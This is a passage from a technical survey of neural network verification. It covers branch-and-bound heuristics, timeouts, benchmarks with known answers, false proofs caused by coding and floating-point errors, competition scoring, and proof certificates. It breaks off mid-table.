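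When verification runs out of time, knowing which labels have been ruled out can be more useful than knowing which regions have been verified. Guo and colleagues point out that a self-driving car may tolerate a dog classified as a cat but not a dog classified as a car. A run that ruled out "car" before time ran out has therefore excluded the more dangerous error. A designer could make this more likely by checking the most dangerous labels first, even when their affinity is low.

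The order in which the verifier splits leaves also affects the overall bound it has reached if it stops early. That bound is the smallest among the leaves, so it cannot rise until the verifier splits the leaf that has it. Oliva's greedy order was designed to find counterexamples quickly, and it nearly always picks that leaf. When a property is true but time runs out before the verifier can prove it, this order should therefore also give a better overall bound than splitting leaves in the order they arise.

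## How a failing heuristic shows up

When every check is sound, a bad heuristic makes a verifier slower and leaves more queries unknown. The differences can be large. On the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, Reluplex solved 79.26% of queries with a limit of two hours each, while the best method that Bunel and colleagues tested solved 98.40% within one hour. (The two methods also compute bounds differently, so the choice of splits explains only part of this.)

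A verifier can return an unknown verdict for reasons other than a failing heuristic. In *NeuroCodeBench 2.0*, a benchmark of neural network code with a 900-second time limit, more than half of the unknown verdicts came near the limit, but almost a third came within the first few seconds. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) attributes the early ones to tools that reject the query outright, so a better heuristic can only help with the late ones.

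### A growing tree and a stalled bound

The clearest symptom is a search tree that keeps growing while the lower bound hardly moves. In the earlier variant of the small network with twenty minor neurons, those neurons together loosen the bound by 0.05. The bound starts at −0.25, and if the heuristic leaves x₁ until last, each level of splits before that raises it by only 0.0025. After ten levels the tree has 1,024 leaves and the bound is −0.225. At that rate the proof needs another 90 levels, but only ten minor neurons are left to split.

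De Palma and colleagues track a running average of how much the bound improves from each subproblem to its children. When splitting improves the bound too little, their tool runs more iterations on each bound. That would be the right response here, since well-chosen slopes prove the property without any splits.

The share of closed leaves is a less reliable signal. In the example, no leaf closes until the verifier splits on x₁, and then they all do. In other searches, 99% of the leaves close quickly and the last few take most of the time.

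*Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification* (Kaulen, König and Hoos, 2025) combines several such signals to predict timeouts. Some are fixed at the start, such as the first lower bound, the number of unstable neurons and the smallest margin that an attack reached. Others change during the run, such as the number of branches, the share of branches already verified and the current bounds. At regular checkpoints, a classifier estimates whether the verifier will finish in time. If the classifier's confidence in a timeout exceeds a chosen threshold, the verifier stops and returns "unknown".

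This reduced total running time by 64% on average and solved about as many queries. The saving is large because unsolved queries use most of the computation. In Kaulen and colleagues' experiments, α,β-CROWN used 1.5 GPU-hours on 929 queries from one benchmark, solving 918, and 51.73 GPU-hours on 500 queries from another, solving 193. They warn that stopping runs that would have succeeded can distort conclusions about a network's robustness, so a high threshold is safer for users who need those conclusions.

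### Heavy tails, restarts and portfolios

A run-time distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of a very long run falls more slowly than exponentially. *Bayes DistNet* (2020) describes heavy tails as a known problem of randomised search, where the same algorithm can take very different times on the same input.

Restarts help in that case. Suppose a verifier with a randomised splitting rule finishes in 10 seconds half the time and in 10,000 seconds otherwise, an average of 5,005 seconds. If it restarts with new random choices after every 10 seconds, it needs two attempts on average, or 20 seconds. But if every run takes at least 60 seconds, a verifier that restarts after 10 never finishes. Doubling the limit after each failed attempt avoids this. Restarting doesn't help with a deterministic rule, because it makes the same choices again.

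There is little direct evidence for restarts in neural network verification, but some tools use related ideas. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) describes a method that explores several search trees before the main search and turns what it proves there into extra constraints for that search. Zhang and colleagues added random exploration to their tool Oliva because the greedy version can get stuck in one part of the tree when its scores are imprecise.

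Another option is to save the leaves of an earlier search and reuse them as the starting point for related queries, as *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* does. This usually speeds up verification but can slow it down when there are too many saved leaves.

Heavy tails can also appear across queries, when one rule is fast on most of them and extremely slow on a few. In that case, a portfolio, which runs several methods on each query, is the better remedy. If three methods take equal turns and the fastest needs 40 seconds alone, the portfolio finishes within about 120 seconds, however slow the other two are.

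Fallback rules run methods in sequence. NNV, as described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, searches for counterexamples first, then tries a loose relaxation, then a tighter one, and finally exact analysis where possible. A failing heuristic can also show up as overhead on easy queries, which this order avoids. A heuristic with this overhead solves fewer queries than a simple rule under a short time limit, even if it solves more under a long one. Lookahead branching limits this overhead by testing trial splits only near the top of the tree.

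### Learned policies on unfamiliar networks

A learned policy may choose badly on a network unlike its training examples, and its output may not reveal this. Lu and Kumar trained their graph network on easy properties of a small network and report similar gains on harder properties and larger networks. All of these were convolutional image classifiers, so the result shows transfer across size and difficulty but is little evidence about other kinds of network. Even within this family, they expected the policy to make some poor choices, so they let it keep learning during the search.

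Swisa and Katz tested each of their two policies only on the benchmark that supplied its training examples, and leave transfer to other networks for future work. Their policies use detailed features such as each neuron's range, which may be very different in other networks. Charon's policy worked on images after tuning on aircraft networks, perhaps because it used only four general measurements.

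A practical test is to run the learned policy and a hand-written rule on a few dozen queries about the new network. The comparison should use the number of queries solved and the total time rather than solver iterations. On the safety queries, Swisa and Katz's policy averaged more iterations than BaBSR (839,000 against 779,000) but took less time and solved two more queries.

### Stress tests with known answers

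If every verifier times out on a query, nobody knows whether the property is true. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) addressed this by using nine constructions to build networks whose robustness follows from their design.

The first uses an integer-programming solver to compute the exact distance to the nearest counterexample for an ordinary small ReLU network. The property is true for any perturbation limit below that distance, and it is hard to verify when the limit is just below it.

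Another construction, called mutually exclusive activation patterns (MEAP), uses pairs of neurons with inputs

z₁ = γ + w·(x − x₀) and z₂ = γ − w·(x − x₀)

where x₀ is the original input and γ is positive. The two always add up to 2γ, so the larger is at least γ. The correct label's score is the smallest of these larger values over all pairs, and every other score is 0, so the correct label always wins. But each neuron may be unstable on its own, and a relaxation that treats them separately allows both to output 0.

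The paired-bias construction exploits a similar weakness in convolutional networks. If b > c, then ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c) is never negative, but relaxing the two terms separately can give a negative lower bound. In the input-corner construction, the wrong labels' scores are convex, so each reaches its maximum over a box at a corner. Troxell and colleagues evaluate the corners and set the scores so that the correct label still has the highest score there.

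Two constructions make the network insensitive to its input. In one, the first layer outputs the same value for every allowed input, so the rest of the network can be arbitrarily large without affecting the answer. In the other, each convolutional block shrinks differences by a factor λ below 1. With λ = 0.9 and ten blocks, at most 35% of the original perturbation remains, which is too little to overcome the correct label's lead.

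Two more constructions use attention, the mechanism by which transformers weigh parts of their input. One bounds how far the attention scores can move and checks that the highest score in each row stays highest. The other gives one part of the input at least a fixed multiple of the other parts' combined weight. The last construction places the original input just far enough from a known point on a polynomial network's decision boundary, then searches for other parts of the boundary inside the allowed set.

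#### Results for five verifiers

The table shows how many of the 225 true properties each tool proved, with a limit of 600 seconds for most queries. A dash means the tool could not process that network.

| Construction (queries) | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Marabou | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distance (31) | 19 | 27 | 19 | 19 | 24 |
| MEAP (14) | 13 | 6 | 14 | 2 | – |
| Paired bias (46) | 36 | 35 | 36 | 34 | 31 |
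| Input corner (22) | 19 | 19 | 19 | 12 | – |
| Constant first layer (5) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Shrinking blocks (50) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Softmax attention (17) | 17 | 17 | 17 | – | – |
| Linear attention (18) | 18 | 18 | – | – | – |
| Polynomial (22) | 16 | 11 | 0 | – | – |

The totals are 193 for α,β-CROWN, 188 for NeuralSAT, 160 for PyRAT and 122 for Marabou. The nnenum rows add up to 105, though the paper's overall count is 102. All tools ran on a server's CPU cores, which probably put those designed for GPUs at a disadvantage.

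These results support using a portfolio of tools. Picking the best tool for each construction would prove 202 properties, nine more than α,β-CROWN alone. On two existing benchmarks, PyRAT proved the most on fully connected digit classifiers (47 of 90), and Marabou proved the most on convolutional networks (20 of 30).

#### Difficulty profiles

To explain the timeouts, Troxell and colleagues compute five measures for each query, without using any verifier's internal data. The last column gives their values for the original small network.

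| Measure | What it estimates | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum margin | The lowest y among sampled inputs | about 0.3 |
| Relative gap | How far simple interval bounds fall below that value, divided by it | (0.3 + 0.25)/0.3 ≈ 1.8 |
| Unstable fraction | The share of neurons that are unstable | 2 of 2 |
| Local-region complexity | The logarithm of the number of distinct gradients found, after rounding | log 4 ≈ 1.4 |
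| Effective gradient dimension | How many inputs y is sensitive to, as the average of (Σ\|gᵢ\|)²/Σgᵢ² for gradient g | 0.55²/0.2525 ≈ 1.2 |

An effective dimension of 1.2 means that y depends mostly on one input, which is consistent with a single split on x₁ proving the property.

Based on these measures, different queries seem to need different remedies. The last 16 digit-classifier queries had relative gaps of at least 200,000, far above the rest, so tighter relaxations seem the most promising improvement for them. Seven of the convolutional queries had effective dimensions above 1,000, and at most two tools proved each of these. The unstable fraction, a natural first guess at the cause of timeouts, had little effect on them when the effective dimension was small. These are correlations from one set of experiments with few repeated runs, and Troxell and colleagues do not present the profile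 as a complete explanation.

#### Faults

Three verifiers reported counterexamples to true properties: Marabou on five queries, NeuralSAT on two and nnenum on one. Many of these errors came from numerical tolerances, for example when the perturbation limit was 99.9% of the exact distance. The integer-programming solver that computed that distance also uses tolerances, so the labels closest to the boundary are slightly less certain.

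The more serious fault appeared in a separate test with limits just above the exact distance, where the properties are false. One routine in a popular verifier (unnamed in the paper) checked the wrong labels one at a time but returned only the result for the last one. If an earlier label had a counterexample and the last did not, the tool could return "verified". The developers have fixed the bug. The main set of 225 queries could not have exposed it, because "verified" was the correct answer to all of them.

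### Timeouts on certifiably trained classifiers

Certified training optimises computed bounds along with accuracy, so that the network is easier to verify. Even so, many queries about such networks remain unsolved. For a new benchmark in the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. Ladner and colleagues report that 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out, and that the rate for one model was 14.33%. The timeouts alone took about 35 days of running time.

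The last column below adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, which gives the highest value that the true robust accuracy could have.

| Images and perturbation limit | Network | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
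| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

In the first pair, the standard network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher, but the wide network could still be more robust because of the timeouts.

The competition benchmark contains only 60 of these queries, chosen to cover a range of difficulty. α,β-CROWN timed out on 18 of them, or 30%, compared with 5% of the full set. A tool's success rate on the benchmark is therefore a poor estimate of its success rate on ordinary images.

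### Reporting unknowns

A summary of the verdicts can mislead even if no verdict is false. Suppose a verifier runs on 100 queries and returns 72 verified, 18 falsified and 10 timeouts. Dropping the timeouts gives a robustness rate of 72/90, or 80%. That rate is correct for all 100 queries only if eight of the ten unsolved properties are true, which nobody has shown.

The unsolved queries are not a random sample. They tend to have small margins, loose bounds or many unstable neurons. On the other hand, attacks find many false properties quickly, so those that remain could be mostly true. The bias could go either way. A sound report would say:

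- 72 verified, 18 falsified and 10 unknown, all ten at the limit of 1,000 seconds
- proved robust on 72% of the queries, with the true share between 72% and 82%

If the 100 queries are a random sample from a larger set, sampling error widens the range to roughly 63% to 88%. More queries would reduce the sampling error, but the ten-point gap would remain if the timeout rate stayed the same.

The way timeouts are counted also affects average times. If the 90 solved queries took 20 seconds each, the average over all 100 is at least 118 seconds, because each of the 10 timeouts took at least 1,000 seconds. The median is still 20 seconds. Swisa and Katz count each timeout as an hour, and working back from their figures for the 170 safety queries shows how much this affects the average.

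| Rule | Timeouts | Average, timeouts as one hour | Average, solved queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 23 | 693 s | 238 s |
| BaBSR | 25 | 776 s | 289 s |
| Polarity | 27 | 771 s | 237 s |
| Pseudo-Impact | 63 | 1,347 s | 21 s |

Pseudo-Impact fails most often, but it looks more than ten times as fast as the others if timeouts are excluded, because it solves only the easy queries. A fairer way to exclude timeouts is to compare methods only on queries that all of them solved, though this doesn't measure performance on the hardest queries. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (2019) compares search depth this way on one property, since an unfinished tree has no final depth.

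#### Tuning to the benchmark

Published success rates may also overstate how well a tool will do on a new user's network. Teams in the 2025 competition knew the benchmark families when they set their tools' parameters, though the organisers had not yet released the final test sets. NNV's team adapted its method to each benchmark, and PyRAT also has modes for different benchmarks, while NeuralSAT ran without tuning. A user with an unfamiliar network has no such settings to start from. Neither competition report measures how much tuning adds to the scores, though Ladner and colleagues suggest less tuning as an idea for future years.

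The Relusplitter benchmark offers a partial check by rewriting a network to compute the same function with more unstable neurons. The correct verdict stays the same, so any drop in the verifier's performance must come from how the network is written.

#### Failed attacks

A timeout often follows an unsuccessful attack, and readers can easily take the combination as evidence of safety. The competition encourages this reading because, as Troxell and colleagues point out, its organisers treat a property as true if no tool finds a valid counterexample. The creators of its vision transformer benchmark removed most queries for which PGD, run with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, found a counterexample. They warn that the remaining queries may not expose unsound verifiers.

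Troxell and colleagues' own benchmark has a small gap of this kind. For the polynomial networks, they run a numerical optimiser from 50 random starting points to look for a boundary inside the allowed set, and they label the property true if it finds none. Verifiers later proved 16 of the 22 properties, but the other six labels still depend on that search.

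## When the sound part is wrong

Branch and bound is proven sound as a method, but users rely on a program's verdict about a network that will run on a particular machine. The program may have bugs, and the computer rounds most of the numbers it calculates. The network may also run on hardware or software that does arithmetic differently from what the verifier assumed. Any of these can make a "verified" verdict false, even if the method is sound and the heuristics are good. These errors are harder to notice than a bad heuristic, which usually causes a timeout, because a false "verified" verdict looks the same as a correct one.

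### Coding errors

Most benchmarks rarely expose a false proof, because nobody knows the right answers to the hard queries. *SoundnessBench* describes a case from the 2023 competition in which the verifier Marabou reported every query about a set of vision transformers as verified. No other tool found a counterexample, so nothing in the results contradicted Marabou. Its answers later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how it used an external solver.

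SoundnessBench avoids this difficulty by planting counterexamples. The network is trained to misclassify an allowed input chosen in advance, while correctly classifying everything nearby that an attack could find. A tool that reports such a property as verified is certainly wrong. The benchmark has 26 small networks with nine architectures, which sort random lists of ten numbers or random images of 5 by 5 pixels into two classes.

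The training loss has two parts. The first applies to the planted input x′, where c is the correct label, t is the wrong one and f gives the scores:

max(0, f_c(x′) − f_t(x′) + 0.01)

This is zero once the wrong label leads by 0.01, so training does not push the lead any higher. A larger lead would make the counterexample easier to find. (The printed formula takes the correct label's score at the original input instead of x′. This looks like a misprint, because a loss of zero would then not guarantee a counterexample.)

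The second part is adversarial training, which used PGD to generate altered inputs in each of 5,000 rounds. The two parts conflict, and correcting one error tends to bring back an earlier one. Training therefore used the last 300 perturbations for each input. In a comparison on four settings, no planted counterexample stayed hidden when training used only the latest perturbation, while between 5.8 and 10 out of ten stayed hidden on average with 300.

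The creators planted ten counterexamples in each network, or 260 in total, and kept the 206 that survived both PGD with 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps and AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. On two of the networks, with allowed perturbations of 0.5 and 0.2, the planted inputs were on average less than 0.001 from the nearest correctly classified point. Each network also comes with ten ordinary queries, so that developers cannot assume every property is false.

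#### False proofs in three tools

The benchmark exposed false proofs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. The first two failed on networks with an average-pooling layer. On one such network with nine hidden counterexamples, both tools reported all nine properties as verified when they split neurons. When they split inputs, α,β-CROWN falsely verified six of the nine and NeuralSAT three. Marabou 2023 reported false proofs for all ten properties of a network with tanh activations and for 19 of 20 properties of vision transformers. A fourth tool, PyRAT, reported no false proofs.

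α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed together because both compute their bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA. An average-pooling layer slides a window across an image and outputs the average at each position. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width, and it gave no warning when a network broke this assumption. If the window moves by less, neighbouring positions overlap and one pixel affects several averages. A calculation that counts the pixel only once can then underestimate how far the output moves. The library's developers fixed the error after receiving the test cases. Nobody has established the cause of Marabou's errors, though its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver.

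#### How large an error the benchmark can detect

A verifier can pass SoundnessBench and still have a serious bug. The SoundnessBench paper measured this by deliberately damaging α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and running them on four of the benchmark's networks. One test shrank the ranges of the inputs and neurons towards their values at the original input. The first false proof appeared only when the ranges shrank by 26% to 50%, depending on the tool and network. The other test made the tools discard a random share of the new subproblems in every round, and the first false proof appeared only when that share reached 38% to 45%.

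A verifier that silently lost a tenth of its subproblems would therefore probably pass, even though it violates the first premise of the soundness proof. The likely reason is that these networks are so hard to verify that even a slightly faulty tool runs out of time before it completes a proof. Tests that use false properties with small violations and loose time limits, such as the one by Troxell and colleagues just above the exact robustness limit, are a useful complement.

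Hidden counterexamples also become less useful as attacks improve, because a tool that finds the counterexample stops before it can produce a false proof. In the original experiments, the verifiers missed most of the hidden counterexamples, but α,β-CROWN correctly falsified 45 of the 60 queries in the 2026 competition's version of the benchmark. SoundnessBench recommends retraining the networks against each new attack.

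### Rounding

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits, and the computer rounds the result of each operation to fit. The order of additions can therefore change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant decimal digits, and a network's output is

y = 1000 + 4 − 1000 − 2

In exact arithmetic, y is 2. Working from left to right, the computer gets 1004, rounds it to 1000, then subtracts 1000 to get 0 and 2 to get −2. If it cancels the two thousands first, nothing needs rounding and it gets 2. So y > 0 is true in exact arithmetic and in the second order, but false in the first.

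Real formats have more digits but behave the same way. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones, and double precision keeps 53, or about sixteen. Evaluated from left to right, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision.

Rounding affects the network's output and the verifier's bounds. A verifier can keep its bounds valid by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, but many tools use faster arithmetic that doesn't do this.

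#### An attack on a complete verifier

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit these errors systematically. They attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns a query into an optimisation problem for Gurobi to solve. The networks were ordinary robust classifiers that they had not tampered with. The attack had three steps.

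1. Darken a test image until MIPVerify only just reports the network as robust around it. The target was a brightness within one ten-millionth of the point where the verdict changes.
2. Use the verifier to find the allowed input on which the correct label's lead is smallest. This lead is close to zero.
3. Add tiny random changes to that input until rounding errors tip the network into the wrong answer.

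They tried this on 64 images with five implementations of the network's convolutional layers, all from the same software library. They found counterexamples to "robust" verdicts in 82 of the 320 cases. The attack worked in half of the 64 cases that used Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors. It worked in 8 to 18 of the 64 cases for each of the other four implementations.

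An obvious remedy is to leave a safety margin, for example by verifying a perturbation limit of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999. Incomplete verifiers already have such a margin because their bounds are loose. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original images of handwritten digits but none of the darkened ones, so this attack could not make it produce a false proof of robustness.

The margin offers no protection if the attacker can also design the network. Jia and Rinard built a network with a neuron whose input, in exact arithmetic, reaches zero but never exceeds it. CROWN proved that the neuron never becomes active. Rounding pushed its input slightly above zero in all five implementations, and later layers can multiply such an error by ten million.

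They also describe a way to remove rounding errors altogether. If every activation is a multiple of one fixed step and every weight is a multiple of another, every exact sum of products is a multiple of the product of the two steps. If that product is 0.01 and the total error is below 0.005, rounding the result to the nearest multiple of 0.01 recovers the exact value. The drawback is that the network has to be designed and trained for such coarse numbers.

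#### False certificates from a verified program

Is a loose method safe in practice if nobody has tampered with the network? Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied this for a very loose and very fast method. A Lipschitz constant L limits how quickly the correct label's lead over another label can change as the input changes. If the lead is m at the original input, and the input may move by a distance of at most ε, the prediction cannot change as long as

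m > L·ε

Tobler and colleagues wrote a program that makes this check in exact arithmetic, and they proved the program correct. This rules out rounding errors in the certifier and coding errors in the parts that the proof covers. But the proof assumes that the network also computes exactly. If L is 2, ε is 0.3 and m is 0.65, the check passes with 0.05 to spare. Rounding errors of 0.03 in the lead at each of two inputs could add up to 0.06, which is more than the check has to spare.

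Murray found counterexamples on all three image classifiers that Tobler and colleagues used, but only for perturbations between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. With 16-bit numbers, counterexamples appeared for perturbations between about 0.0004 and 0.009. A search around ordinary test images found none at the usual perturbation limits. This search was incomplete, but it supports the view that rounding rarely matters for normally trained networks in single precision.

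The result changed when Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelled it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this has almost no effect, for the same reason that adding and subtracting 1000 has none in the example above, but in single precision it makes the rounding errors about a million times larger. The network's accuracy barely changed, from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of the certified images, the search found an image within the allowed distance that the network classified differently. On a similarly altered classifier of colour photographs, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

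Murray's remedy adds a term to the check, so that the lead must exceed L·ε plus a bound on how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere in the allowed set. The new certifier rejected every certificate that the search had refuted. It certified slightly fewer inputs on all the models except the photograph classifier, where the loss was larger, but measuring the network's behaviour in double precision before deployment recovered most of that loss. Some other methods lose many more certificates when they account for rounding. In single precision, an existing verifier called GPUPoly lost most of its certificates on most of the models because of the way it does this.

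Murray checked the theory by machine, which proves the bound on rounding. The Python program that computes the bound and produced these results is unverified, so it could still contain a bug.

### The verified network and the deployed one

Even a verifier that handles its own rounding perfectly may analyze a different computation from the one users run. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two guarantees. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact output. It is practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed network can produce, including those that result from a different precision or order of additions. They prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness.

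Their attack hides a detector inside a network. The detector is a single neuron that adds up fixed numbers, such as

1 + 1 + … + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³

with 512 ones. In double precision, adding from left to right gives 512. If the computer starts with 2⁵³ instead, each added 1 disappears in rounding and the result is 0. The attacker connects the neuron to the rest of the network so that one result leaves the predictions alone and the other changes them.

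Rounding outwards does not help here. A verifier that adds from left to right never rounds, because 2⁵³ + 512 fits the format exactly. Its interval therefore contains only 512, which is the correct result in exact arithmetic and for the verifier's own order of addition, but the interval excludes 0. Outward rounding does help when the verifier's own calculation rounds. For 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, the verifier widens the interval at the first step, so the result contains both 0 and 1.

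The attack can depend on settings that most users would consider harmless. One network with a hidden detector classified 98.11% of test images correctly when PyTorch, a common machine learning library, processed them on a graphics processor in batches of ten. Its accuracy fell to 0.11% when PyTorch processed them one at a time, because the batch size changed the order of the additions.

Szász and colleagues tested ten configurations of eight verifiers on 100 images. All ten missed both a detector that responds to precision and one based on the sum with 512 ones. Six missed an easier sum, and none missed the easiest. The result for the 512 ones needs some caution because none of the eight deployment environments they tried triggered that detector. A user with a fixed, known environment would not be at risk from it. But Szász and colleagues reasonably argue that a verifier should cover every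 possible order if nobody knows which one the deployed system uses.

They suspect that finding the order with the lowest or highest result is NP-hard. Even then, a practically sound verifier would not be ruled out, because a bound can be valid without being exact. A textbook result limits the error of adding n numbers in any order to about (n − 1)·u·Σ|xᵢ|, where u is 2⁻⁵³ in double precision. For the detector with 512 ones, this limit is about 1,026, and the interval 512 ± 1,026 contains 0. Such bounds would make proofs harder to obtain, and the user would still need to know the precision.

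The alternative is to fix the environment. If the deployed network always adds in the same order, with known precision and rounding, interval arithmetic that follows the same steps is practically sound. Jia and Rinard suggest at least stating which implementations a verifier's results cover. PyRAT comes close to this, since its developers claim floating-point soundness only when it runs on a CPU.

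#### Verifying the code itself

A more direct approach is to verify the program that will run. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* introduces NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a benchmark of 912 verification tasks written in C. The tasks range from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The tools are general software verifiers, which reason about floating-point operations as the program performs them.

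On average, the eight tools in that evaluation solved only about 11% of the tasks correctly and gave wrong verdicts on about 3%, so roughly one in five of their definite answers was wrong. Reasoning about the real code closes the gap between the verified model and the deployed one, but it makes the verifier more complex and gives its developers more chances to make mistakes. Wrong verdicts became less common after the benchmark's release, so its known answers seem to have helped developers find their mistakes.

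### What the competition's error counts mean

VNN-COMP 2026 awarded ten points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for an incorrect one. To decide which answers were correct, the organisers accepted "falsified" only with a valid counterexample, and accepted "verified" unless another tool supplied a valid counterexample.

The organisers made the test for a valid counterexample stricter in 2026. In earlier years, a counterexample's input could lie slightly outside the allowed set, which can make a true property look false. For example, let y = 1.00005 − x, with x at most 1. The property y > 0 is true, since y is at least 0.00005. But with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input, x = 1.0001 is acceptable and gives y = −0.00005.

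Under the new rule, the input must satisfy its limits exactly. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. If the output also violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and counts against any tool that reported "verified". If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still receives full points, but its counterexample does not count against other tools. In the example, x = 1 gives y = 0.00005, so one tool could score for "falsified" and another for "verified" on the same query. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise, because ONNX Runtime also rounds and a different program might classify a borderline input differently.

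Eight of the 13 tools had at least one result marked as incorrect in the main track.

| Tool | Results marked incorrect | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, including 661 on safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 on three others |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distribution shifts, 3 on ACAS Xu |
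| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These counts mix two different errors. One is a false proof, where the tool reports "verified" but the property does not hold. The other is a "falsified" verdict with a missing or invalid counterexample, though the verdict itself may be correct. Users can easily detect a bad counterexample, but not a false proof.

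Most of Agate's penalties are of the second kind. Its developer, David Shriver, attributes the invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that processes them before output, and has since fixed it. On safeNLP, a set of sentence classifiers, α,β-CROWN found 662 false properties and Agate received 661 penalties. The bug may not explain all of Agate's penalties, because at least 14 were for properties that α,β-CROWN proved true.

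The published totals do not show how many of NeuralSAT's 86 penalties on safeNLP were for false proofs and how many were for bad counterexamples. Most must concern properties that fail, because NeuralSAT correctly verified 390 of the 418 that hold. The totals also do not show which error led to the single penalty of the winner, α,β-CROWN, on the benchmark its own team had proposed.

The penalties also affected the ranking less than the rule suggests. A tool's score on a benchmark cannot fall below zero, so Agate's −97,530 points on safeNLP counted against it no more than NeuralSAT's −3,270 did against NeuralSAT. NeuralSAT still finished fourth, and would have finished third if its incorrect answers had all been "unknown". On SoundnessBench, one penalty put α,β-CROWN behind vibecheck, a verifier written with an AI coding tool, although α,β-CROWN had solved six more queries.

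#### Errors that the competition cannot see

A tool with a low count is not necessarily sound, because a false proof is penalised only if another tool refutes it. The organisers relied on other tools to refute false proofs even for benchmarks with known answers, such as SAT ReLU, which encodes 50 logic puzzles that have a solution and 50 that do not. Ladner and colleagues say they will explore using such answers as ground truth.

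SobolBox's "verified" answers rest on sampling rather than proof, but the organisers counted 204 of them as correct. Most were probably true, since other tools proved many of the same properties. But on the cGAN benchmark, which tests image generators, no other tool proved more than eight properties. SobolBox received credit for verifying nine because nobody contradicted the extra answer.

The vision transformer benchmark raises the same problem on a larger scale. ACT reported all 200 properties as verified, while α,β-CROWN verified 123 and no tool falsified any. ACT may have a better method for these networks. However, Marabou's perfect score on this benchmark in 2023 was unsound, and the benchmark's creators had removed most of the queries with known counterexamples. The competition's version of SoundnessBench has no transformers, so it could not test ACT's result either.

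### When tools agree

Agreement between two verifiers is good evidence only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose two verifiers each claim to prove 1% of false properties. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.01% of false properties. If half of each verifier's errors come from a library they share, both are wrong on at least 0.5%, or fifty times as many.

The average-pooling bug is a real example of this. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT have different search procedures and different developers, but they agreed on nine false proofs because auto_LiRPA computed the bounds for both. Their agreement was still evidence that neither search had lost a subproblem, but not that the bounds were correct. SuperSimple also uses auto_LiRPA, so running it as well would not have helped much.

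Shared solvers create a similar dependence. Six tools in the 2026 competition use Gurobi, two of them optionally. Bright is more independent of auto_LiRPA because its developers rewrote the same bounding methods in another programming framework. It would probably not repeat a coding error in the library, but it would repeat a mistake in the published mathematics.

Separately written tools can still miss the same error if they make the same assumption. Szász and colleagues tested ten configurations, which included several bounding methods and separately written programs. All ten missed the precision detector, and none modelled the precision of the deployed network.

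A second tool must also be able to answer the query. PyRAT does not use auto_LiRPA, but on the average-pooling networks in SoundnessBench it neither verified nor falsified anything within the time limit. A user who ran all three tools would have seen two "verified" verdicts and one "unknown", with no sign of a problem. Independent tools are most likely to time out on the hardest queries, where a false proof is also most difficult to detect. Checking a proof certificate avoids this difficulty because the checker does not have to repeat the search.

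## Checking the proof instead of the prover

A certificate is a record of a proof that a separate program, the checker, can accept or reject. If a sound checker accepts it, the property holds even if the verifier has bugs. The trusted base, meaning everything that must be correct for the verdict to be correct, shrinks to the checker, the computer it runs on and the statement of the query. The splitting rule, the numerical search for slopes and the GPU code are no longer part of it, so developers can change them without risking a wrong verdict.

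### A certificate for the small network

For the small network

y = 0.3 + ReLU(x₁) − 0.5·x₁ + 0.1·ReLU(x₂) − 0.05·x₂

a certificate of y > 0 needs one split, on the sign of x₁, and three numbers for each half. On the half where x₁ ≥ 0, ReLU(x₁) equals x₁, so y = 0.3 + 0.5·x₁ + 0.1·ReLU(x₂) − 0.05·x₂. The certificate lists three constraints that hold there, with a multiplier for each.

| Constraint | Multiplier | Result |
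|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≥ 0 | 0.5 | 0.5·x₁ ≥ 0 |
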